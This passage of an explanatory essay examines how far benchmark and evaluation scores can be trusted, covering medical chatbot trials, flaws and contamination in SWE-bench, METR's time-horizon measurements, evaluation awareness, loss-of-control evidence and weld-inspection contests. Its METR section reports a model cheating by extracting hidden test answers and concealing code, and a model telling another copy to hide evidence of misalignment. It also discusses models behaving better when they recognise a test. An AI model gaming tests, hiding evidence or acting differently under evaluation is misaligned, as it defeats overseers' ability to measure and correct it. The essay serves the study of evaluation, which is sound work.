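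The terms are also not really shares of cases. $V_2$ is a coefficient of agreement that falls with any difference between simulated and real results. A simulator that always overstated a chatbot's score by ten points would lower $V_2$, even though a tester could fully correct the error by subtracting ten points.

Bean and colleagues' results can be multiplied without this difficulty because each factor is measured on what remained after the previous stage, whereas Caban's terms usually come from separate studies. The model alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. In conversations with users, it did so at about 72% of that rate, and users then chose a relevant condition about half as often as the model named one, which gives 34%. This is approximate, since a user could name a relevant condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

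Caban's cut-offs are hard to defend for the same reason. He separately proposes minimum values of 0.70 for simulated users and 0.80 for a judge whose scores are used to decide on deployment. A test that just met both would need a task term above 0.89 for its total to exceed 0.50.

In practice, testers can seldom calculate the total. Caban could not calculate it for any of the four benchmarks he examined. Three mark answers by a fixed rule, so there is no second rater to agree or disagree with it, and nobody has published the necessary comparison for the fourth. Human raters can also disagree. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters reassessed some of the conversations from Bean and colleagues' trial, and where a chatbot had failed to reply, one saw a technical fault and the other saw "hostile" behaviour.

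Caban's most useful advice, which doesn't depend on multiplication, is to run at least 50 of the same tasks with simulated and real users before trusting the simulation. A similar comparison in Bean and colleagues' trial found no relationship between simulated and real users' results for naming conditions. That is enough to reject the simulated score as evidence about real users, however good the tasks and the judge are.

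### A chatbot in a working clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's chatbot based on its Gemini 2.5 models, with real patients. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a primary care clinic in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised its understanding for them to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. The clinic sent the clinician a transcript.

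A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, became very distressed or asked to stop, or if AMIE might cause clinical harm. The physician never had to stop a conversation but stepped in with a comment three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation.

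Eight weeks later, three physicians established a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments, using the patients' records. AMIE's list of up to seven suggestions included that diagnosis in 90% of cases. The diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and was its first suggestion in 56%. The 90% figure is useful to a clinician who wants a reminder of what to consider, but the 56% figure is more relevant to a patient who will probably believe the first suggestion.

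For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. Many of those clinicians had seen AMIE's suggestions, which may have influenced them. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, for the other 46 patients, whose diagnoses were confirmed by a test.

Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in diagnostic quality or plan safety. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and they also had AMIE's transcript. The comparison therefore can't show how either would have done alone.

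The results are a good basis for a larger trial with the same supervision, and arguably for letting AMIE take histories in similar clinics while a physician watches. They are much weaker support for letting it work unsupervised because, as in the first phase of Utah's renewal pilot, the safety record reflects the AI and the physician together. The sample is also small. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. The researchers switched to a smaller, faster version of Gemini after 50 conversations, so the limit for either version alone is about 6%.

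The study also excluded pregnant patients and people seeking mental health care, and clinic staff had already checked that nobody needed emergency care. AMIE's patients therefore never faced the choice that most of Bean and colleagues' participants got wrong. AMIE was designed to ask for missing information, and a clinician then sorted through its suggestions. These two steps covered both points at which the public had lost information. That may be why the clinic study went well, but the study had no comparison group to confirm this.

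### What a cheap test can decide

Tests without patients are still worth running first. Suppose a health service requires a chatbot's users to choose the right level of care 80% of the time. The best of Bean and colleagues' three models was right 64.7% of the time alone, so the service could reject all three without recruiting anyone. This assumes that users rarely improve on the model's answer. In the study, people using the models did worse than the models alone. A few users steered a chatbot away from a mistake, but not often enough to raise the average.

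If the chatbot only had to do better than people using a search engine, who were right about 43% of the time, all three models would pass on their solo scores of 49% to 65% but fail with real users. A low solo score can therefore be enough to reject a chatbot, but a high one only justifies testing it with people. Solo scores are also a poor way to choose between models that pass. A different model comes first in each column of the table above, although some of those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

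Testing with people doesn't have to be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for the 1,298 they counted, plus the cost of running the study. A clinic trial with a physician watching every conversation costs far more per patient, so it makes sense to find the obvious faults beforehand. Google's team refined AMIE with simulated patients and had tested earlier versions with actors. In the clinic, they reviewed the data from the first ten patients before recruiting more.

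Real patients rated AMIE's conversations lower than the actors did, especially on trust, so even the actors were an imperfect guide. But cheap tests are well suited to checking an update. Before replacing a version that patients have already used, a developer can run both versions on the same cases. If the new version scores much lower, that is a good reason to keep the old one. Similar scores don't show whether patients will understand the new version equally well.

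## Scores behind risk judgements on frontier models

AI developers also use scores to judge whether a model has become dangerous, in which case a high score can be a reason for caution rather than release. The makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have to estimate whether a new model could carry out long software projects, or even AI research, without human help. In 2026, serious problems emerged with two of the measures they had relied on for these estimates.

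### How SWE-bench Verified scores a repair

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks. Each comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's programmers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to repair the code.

A program then runs two groups of tests that the model cannot see. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model has solved the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model's score is the share of tasks on which it passes every test in both groups.

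OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says the company released the set that August because the original SWE-bench made models look weaker than they were. One of the original tasks described a setting that a function ignored. To pass, the model had to reproduce the exact wording of a warning message that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewing each task. It dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the old one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

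OpenAI had a safety reason for making the test fairer. Under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, it rated how autonomously its models could act. The ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the Medium level, so a test that understated this ability could make a model seem safer than it was.

SWE-bench Verified was one of several evaluations for the Medium risk level. OpenAI warned at the time that the benchmark covered a narrow part of that level, and that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training because the projects they came from were public.

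The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files and edit code. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one scaffold and 28.3% with another. A developer who tests a model with a poor scaffold can therefore miss an ability that someone else finds after release by using a better one.

### What the 2026 audit found

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results.

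The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not specify, such as a function with a particular name, and so rejected correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% does not estimate the share of faulty tasks in the whole set. The audit found faults in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because it did not cover the other 362. "Verified" had meant that three developers looked at each task and saw nothing seriously wrong, but they evidently missed many faults.

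OpenAI also looked for contamination, where a model has seen the test problems or their solutions during training. An early sign was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that a release of the software around that time had added the parameter.

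To test how much models remembered about the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns for each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had been given the original fix and could have revealed it, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. The published results show that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to any model's score.

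OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### How the score lost its meaning

Nobody had changed how to calculate the score. It was still the share of 500 tasks on which a model passed every test, but the models had changed. Let $f$ be the share of faulty tasks, $s$ the share of sound tasks that a model solves, and $r$ the share of faulty tasks that it passes anyway. Then

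$$\text{score} = (1-f)\,s + f\,r.$$

With 82 faulty tasks, $f$ is 16.4%. The best score rose by about 42 points, from GPT-4o's 33.2% to the later 74.9%. Faulty tasks could account for at most 16.4 of those points, so most of the rise came from tasks with no known fault, although memorisation may have helped on those tasks too.

The next six points, however, amount to only 30 tasks. A model could gain them by improving from 85% to 92% on the sound tasks, or by staying at 85% and passing 30 more of the 82 faulty ones, for instance because it had seen the fixes. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved would be enough to account for the gain. OpenAI doesn't say how many of those tasks earlier models had also solved, so the six points may still reflect real progress, but we can't tell from the score alone.

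In Kane's terms, the scoring inference had been weak since 2024. The weakness became a serious problem only after models had solved most of the sound tasks, hundreds of which they had previously failed.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that the differences mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, so an expiry date based on age alone would miss many saturated benchmarks.

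SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has longer and more realistic tasks, but the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and retracted its recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher used their findings to make the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, which resulted in a count of 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

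Either count makes the top score hard to interpret. If 34.1% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 65.9%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken tasks.

Some of these were probably tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task left out. The faults therefore both raise and lower the score, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it.

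### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, uses a measure that isn't capped at 100%, the *50% time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR's researchers, introduced it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task typically takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

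To find the horizon $h$, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

When $t = h$, the probability is one half. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed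 information about the hidden tests.

The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

An invented example helps explain why the estimates differ so much. Suppose the slope is $\beta = 0.5$ and the longest tasks take a person 16 hours. If the curve gives a 45% chance of success on those tasks, the horizon is about 11 hours. If it gives an 80% chance, the horizon is 256 hours, because the curve falls to 50% only far beyond the longest task. Scoring a few long tasks differently can therefore change the estimate by a large factor.

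METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. The first depends on METR having caught the cheating and on its decision to count it as failure. The second leaves out the cheating attempts, which left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. This could also bias the result upwards, since cheating helps a model most on tasks that it cannot do honestly. The third is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

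The best way to score cheating also depends on the decision. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because it cannot use a program written only to satisfy the tests. Someone assessing whether a model could get around security restrictions would want to know that it found the hidden answer, and marking the attempt as a failure would conceal that. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating depends partly on the test.

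METR published intervals for its first two estimates, unlike most of the 445 benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review. These intervals cover sampling error under one treatment of cheating, but not the uncertainty about which treatment to use.

### The evidence METR used instead

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not meet the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together, these suggested that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks.

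That is a reasonable argument for a threshold as high as full automation. If existing models were well short of it, METR only needed to know that this one was not far more capable than they were, and it could establish that without knowing whether the horizon was 11 hours or 71. But an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs sharply from the trend, which is also when a risk evaluation matters most. The other benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was judging.

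In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Even the top of that interval was under six hours, so the measurement gave some support to that judgement. In the later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon could not rule out a very large jump, so the risk judgement had to rest almost entirely on the other evidence.

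METR also disclosed limits on its independence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and shared several incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI was catching this, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer problems, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. A lower incident count could therefore mean that the model behaves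 better or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect, and METR thinks that telling which is true requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### From test tasks to research work

Later in 2026, METR and the developers published evidence more directly relevant to the risk judgement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

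Programs can check most coding tasks, which makes it easier to test models on them and to train models to do them. Choosing a research direction is harder to check. A time horizon based on coding tasks could therefore overstate how close a model is to automating the choice of research directions.

OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration*, its November update on how much AI speeds up its work, estimates how often coding agents completed real internal research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached a 50% success rate on METR's suite for tasks that would take a person about 11 hours, even with cheating counted as failure.

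Naam argues from data like these, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap is large, and he is probably right about its direction. Its exact size is less informative, because OpenAI and METR used different tasks, and a person's estimated time for a messy internal task is a different measure from a recorded time on a tidy one. OpenAI's figures also cover whatever agents its staff were using that month, not one fixed model.

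The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, as it did for the customer-service system in the earlier invented example. A developer could automate most of the monitoring and still need people for nearly everything else.

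From August to October, METR also studied how AI affected research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It gave very little weight to informal staff polls in which some employees put their own speed-up as high as 12 times.

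The whole range is above 1, so the estimate supports the claim that progress has sped up. It is much less useful for deciding whether the acceleration has reached a given level, such as twofold. The index behind the estimate also measures tasks that are easy to check, which METR said could exaggerate the improvement.

Outsiders cannot examine much of the argument. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR accepted that readers would have to trust its judgement more than METR would like.

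### When a model recognises the test

A test of a model's conduct is meant to show how the model will behave in use. The test is much weaker evidence of this if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It can also matter for tests of ability, because a model could deliberately do worse on a test of a dangerous ability.

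Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 0.1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 2% when it doesn't, and that it recognises 90% of tests. The testers will measure a rate of $0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 0.29\%$. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the rate in use will be 2%, about seven times as high. Running more tests would make the 0.29% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 2%.

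Researchers usually can't check such a gap, because they don't know how the model would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real. So in 2025, Hua and colleagues deliberately created one. They trained a model to write type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. They also trained it to treat any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation.

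The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to push it towards treating a test as real use. The model wrote fewer type hints, which brought its behaviour closer to its known behaviour in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describe the experiment.

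This result is good evidence that testers can sometimes counteract evaluation awareness. But the researchers had created the behaviour on purpose, and it was harmless and easy to count. A difference between test and deployment behaviour that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find and reverse. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have. With an ordinary model, evaluators also don't know in advance how it behaves in deployment, so they can't check the result against that behaviour.

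Studies disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, so testers can't apply a standard correction for it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models took covert actions by inserting or removing reasoning about being in a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found effects whose size and direction varied from model to model. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that when reasoning models mention a test, it has little effect on what they do.

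Counting how often a model mentions the test is not enough either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined successive training stages of Olmo, a family of open models. They looked for a representation of "this is an evaluation" in the activations, used another language model to judge whether the text mentioned it, and tested whether altering the activations changed the output. Awareness was present before any assistant training. It grew during the first stage of that training and then stayed stable, while the effect of altering the activations kept growing. They conclude that testers need to distinguish what a model represents internally from what it puts into words. The pattern may not hold for frontier models, which are much more capable than Olmo models.

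If a new model mentions being tested far less often than its predecessor did, it may recognise fewer tests, or recognise just as many but mention them less.

Evaluation awareness has already prevented at least one judgement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. That seems better than publishing a reassuring score with a warning, since people tend to repeat the score without the warning.

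### Permitting a release and triggering caution

A developer might use a low score on a test of a dangerous ability to justify releasing a model, or a high score to trigger extra safeguards. These uses need different amounts of evidence because errors in each have different consequences.

The developer faces the same trade-off as a clinician deciding when to act on the sepsis alarm. A miss means releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and a false alarm means adding unnecessary safeguards. Let $P$ be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, given all the evidence. If the safeguards work and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add them once $P$ exceeds 1%. One worrying result from a mediocre test can easily raise $P$ above 1%. To justify releasing the model without safeguards, the evidence has to bring $P$ below 1%, and a mediocre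 test can't do that however low the score is, because too many other things could explain a low score.

It also matters whether an error raises or lowers a score. Tests that reject correct solutions understate a model's ability, which is dangerous if a low score permits release. Contamination overstates ability, which at worst makes a release decision too cautious, but it also misleads customers choosing a model for programming. SWE-bench Verified has both faults, so it is a poor basis for either decision.

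Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, mostly weakens the case for deployment, because good conduct in a test may not continue in use. A harmful action in a test is a reason to investigate whether or not the model recognised the test. It isn't proof of danger, because a model may treat an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and play along.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties that could lead to people losing control of an AI system, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right property, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its results would apply outside the experiment.

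None of the 19 studies scored highly on the last of these. Uuk and colleagues concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence has serious limitations, not that the risk is small. They argue that even weak plausibility justifies looking for better evidence, because the harm might be irreversible.

Their ratings involve a lot of judgement. They rated situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring "weakly plausible". The studies covered systems only up to mid-2025. OpenAI has since reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

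One objection to the precautionary use of scores is that it has no obvious limit. If weak evidence is enough to trigger caution, and every frontier model produces some, then caution applies to every model and no longer distinguishes between them. Uuk and colleagues themselves warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

The same trade-off suggests an answer, which is to match the precaution to the strength of the evidence. If a miss is 999 times as costly as some extra monitoring, the monitoring is worthwhile once $P$ exceeds 0.1%. If a miss is only nine times as costly as withholding a useful model for a year, withholding it requires a $P$ above 10%. (These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones.)

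OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 was an intermediate response, in which a risk rating triggered precautions without preventing release. The model was the first OpenAI had released externally that met the framework's High level for AI self-improvement, one step below Critical. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to the model. The case for release then depended on whether those safeguards were good enough, and thezvi doubts they would be if it mattered most.

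For some abilities, developers may never be able to obtain a score that justifies release. Uuk and colleagues argue that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, since nobody should release a model onto the internet to find out whether it can copy itself and evade capture. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes studying developers' internal use of AI directly, including whether their agents could cause serious harm without being caught. The risk judgement then depends partly on safeguards rather than on the model alone, and developers can test those safeguards by having people or other models try to defeat them.

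## Operating domains in weld inspection and automated driving

Engineers who build an automated weld inspector or a driverless shuttle can try to list all the conditions that a test score ought to cover. They call this list the *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the conditions in which they have designed the system to work. A frontier model's developer can never complete such a list, because people can ask the model to do almost anything.

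The idea of an operating domain comes mainly from automated driving. In the French white paper *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes*, Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues (2024) define it to include the road and digital infrastructure, the surroundings, the traffic and the vehicle's abilities. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, argue in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that every AI system would benefit from a stated operating domain. They draw on a 2025 German specification for railways.

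An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a maker intends its system to operate, while the domain of validity covers only the conditions in which someone has shown a result to hold. A maker can declare any ODD, but then needs tests that cover all of it.

Testers can check a claim about a weld inspector's accuracy only if it specifies which images it covers. For example, the claim might be that the inspector passes at most one defective weld in 1,000 (an invented error rate) when the image has a brightness of 60 to 140 lumens and the weld is rotated by no more than 10°. Testers can collect such images and count the misses. Only misses within those ranges count against the claim, so a miss at 25° would not.

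### The weld-inspection challenge

The brightness and rotation limits come from a contest that the French research institute IRT SystemX organised in 2025 with the carmaker Renault. The contest grew out of Confiance.ai, a government-supported French research programme on trustworthy industrial AI. At Renault, a person inspects the welds on car bodies, partly for legal reasons, and the company wanted AI to reduce the number of inspections.

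The contest page *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* describes a system that receives a photograph of a weld and answers OK, KO (defective) or UNKNOWN. An operator reviews every weld marked KO or UNKNOWN, so the deployment decision is whether to let welds marked OK skip human inspection. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* adds that the system must never mark a defective weld as OK.

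Besides the limits on brightness and rotation, the declared domain allows the part to be up to 5 millimetres (about 100 pixels) out of position. It also allows varying blur, because the production line vibrates. The system should answer UNKNOWN to any image outside the domain.

### From the domain to the tests

*ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* describes how the organisers derived their tests from this domain. Since the line vibrates, for example, a blurred photograph should get the same answer as a sharp one, provided the weld is still visible. The organisers specified the behaviour they wanted, worked out what images would test it, and selected or generated those images. They then checked that the images were representative, set criteria, chose metrics, and combined the metrics into one score for each of six attributes.

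| Attribute | What the organisers measured | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Cost of errors, a standard accuracy measure and speed, on ordinary images | 0.30 |
| Robustness | Accuracy as blur, brightness, rotation and position change | 0.25 |
| Monitoring | Ability to distinguish images inside the domain from those outside it | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty | Whether stated probabilities match actual error rates and would reduce costs | 0.15 |
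| Generalisation | Performance on types of weld left out of training | 0.05 |
| Drift | Cost of errors, and detection of unusable images, as image quality gradually worsens | 0.05 |

The organisers rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1, multiplied it by its weight and added the results:

$$\text{total} = 0.30P + 0.25R + 0.20M + 0.15U + 0.05G + 0.05D.$$

The tests don't match the declared domain exactly. The organisers rotated images by up to 30°, although the declared limit is 10°, and shifted them by at most 20 pixels in each direction, although the domain allows 100. A system could therefore lose marks for failing at a rotation of 25°, which is outside the domain, and the tests would not detect a failure at a shift of 60 pixels, which is inside it. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, specialists who cite the case, give the rotation limit as 30°, whereas the contest page gives 10°.

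The limits for blur and brightness are harder to apply. The organisers explain in their *FAQ* that an image is outside the domain when a human eye can no longer see the weld. When a contestant asked about a dark photograph, they called it ambiguous and said it was probably just outside. They tested monitoring only on images that people would find easy to classify, so a high monitoring score is weak evidence of how well a system handles borderline photographs.

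### What the cost of a missed defect implies

The performance score uses a table of costs for each combination of weld and answer:

| | System answers OK | System answers UNKNOWN | System answers KO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good weld** | 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| **Defective weld** | 3,000 | 41 | 26.4 |

These costs imply a threshold, as in the sepsis case. If $p$ is the probability that a weld is defective, answering OK is cheaper than answering UNKNOWN when

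$$3000p + 0.4(1-p) < 41p + 20(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 0.66%, or one in 152. The designers of a later system used a similar calculation to stop it from answering "uncertain" too often, according to *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*.

The contest data held 22,851 images, of which only 500 showed defects. A system that always answered OK would be right 97.8% of the time, but at an average cost of about 66 per image. Sending every image to the operator would cost about 20. (These figures leave out the weights that the organisers gave to different seams.)

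Under these costs, a system could nevertheless save Renault money while breaking the company's safety rule that a defective weld must never pass. In 1,000 typical images, about 22 show defects. A system that passed all the good welds and six of the 22 defective ones would still cost less than a full human review.

The contest also could not have shown that a system catches every defect. If the organisers' 20% test split came from these images, it contained about 100 defective welds. By the rule of three, a system that caught all 100 could still miss up to 3% of defects in use.

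The other part of the performance score is less sensitive to missed defects. In June 2025 the organisers replaced its original measure, precision, with F1. F1 gives a missed defect and a false alarm equal weight, although in the organisers' own table the penalty for a missed defect is 100 times that for a false alarm.

### Two systems with identical performance

To illustrate the scoring, the organisers made up four solutions and ran them through their evaluation software. One was perfect and one answered at random. The other two, Solu-No-Trust and Solu-With-Trust, shared a base solution, but Solu-With-Trust was also supposed to have mechanisms for handling uncertainty, disturbed images, images outside the domain, and drift.

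The two systems scored the same on performance and generalisation, but Solu-With-Trust scored significantly higher on uncertainty, robustness, monitoring and drift. Tests using only ordinary images and new types of weld would have given no reason to prefer either system. Performance and generalisation make up only 35% of the total score, so two systems that tie on both can still differ by up to 65 points out of 100.

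The organisers wrote the answers of all four solutions by hand, so the comparison shows only that the protocol can distinguish two such systems. It doesn't show that anyone has built a mechanism that produces the improvement. It also doesn't show that the system with the higher total would miss fewer defects at Renault, which depends on how often the line produces blurred, badly lit or otherwise unusual photographs.

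### Whether a total can make up for one failure

Suppose one system scores 0.8 on every attribute, and another scores 1 on everything except monitoring, where it scores 0. Both have a total of 0.80. The second does better on ordinary images but doesn't detect when an image is outside its domain, so it may mark a defective weld as OK in a photograph too dark for anyone to judge. A factory that needs such images returned to the operator should reject the second system regardless of its total.

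Failures on attributes with small weights are even easier to miss. A system that failed the drift test completely but was otherwise perfect would score 95 out of 100. The organisers report scores of roughly 95 to 99 for a simulated system they call very good, which misclassifies at most 1% of welds and has a 1% error rate in recognising images outside the domain.

A weighted total suits a contest, because any ranking needs some way to weigh one strength against another. Under the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Terms & Conditions*, the total determined the ranking for a first prize of €4,000. Deployment is a different decision because a factory can also reject every system in the ranking.

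An alternative is to set a pass mark for each attribute. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a Confiance.ai method that does this for robustness. Engineers state the largest change in behaviour they can tolerate at a given level of disturbance, then test whether the system stays within it. The method was tried on weld inspection, but the results are confidential.

In *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*, Confiance.ai researchers Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) propose another way to combine attributes. They use tropical algebra, a kind of arithmetic in which taking the minimum or maximum replaces addition. If the total is the minimum of the attribute scores, a high score on one attribute can't make up for a low score on another.

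With pass marks and minimums, a factory can also reject an adequate system. Suppose a system is good enough on all six attributes and has an independent 95% chance of passing each test. It will pass all six only about 74% of the time ($0.95^6$). A factory could reduce this problem by setting pass marks only for the attributes that safety depends on, here missed defects and monitoring, and using the total to choose among the systems that pass.

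IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* reports that Renault's quality managers were reluctant to use AI at stations where an operator checked the welds, especially critical ones, even after earlier work had shown that it was feasible. Their caution seems justified, because 100 defective test images can prove little about rare misses.

### Driving reports as evidence

Renault could choose the images for its tests, but people who compare automated driving systems often have to use reports that regulators required companies to file. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that such reports are useful for monitoring but can't by themselves show which system is safer.

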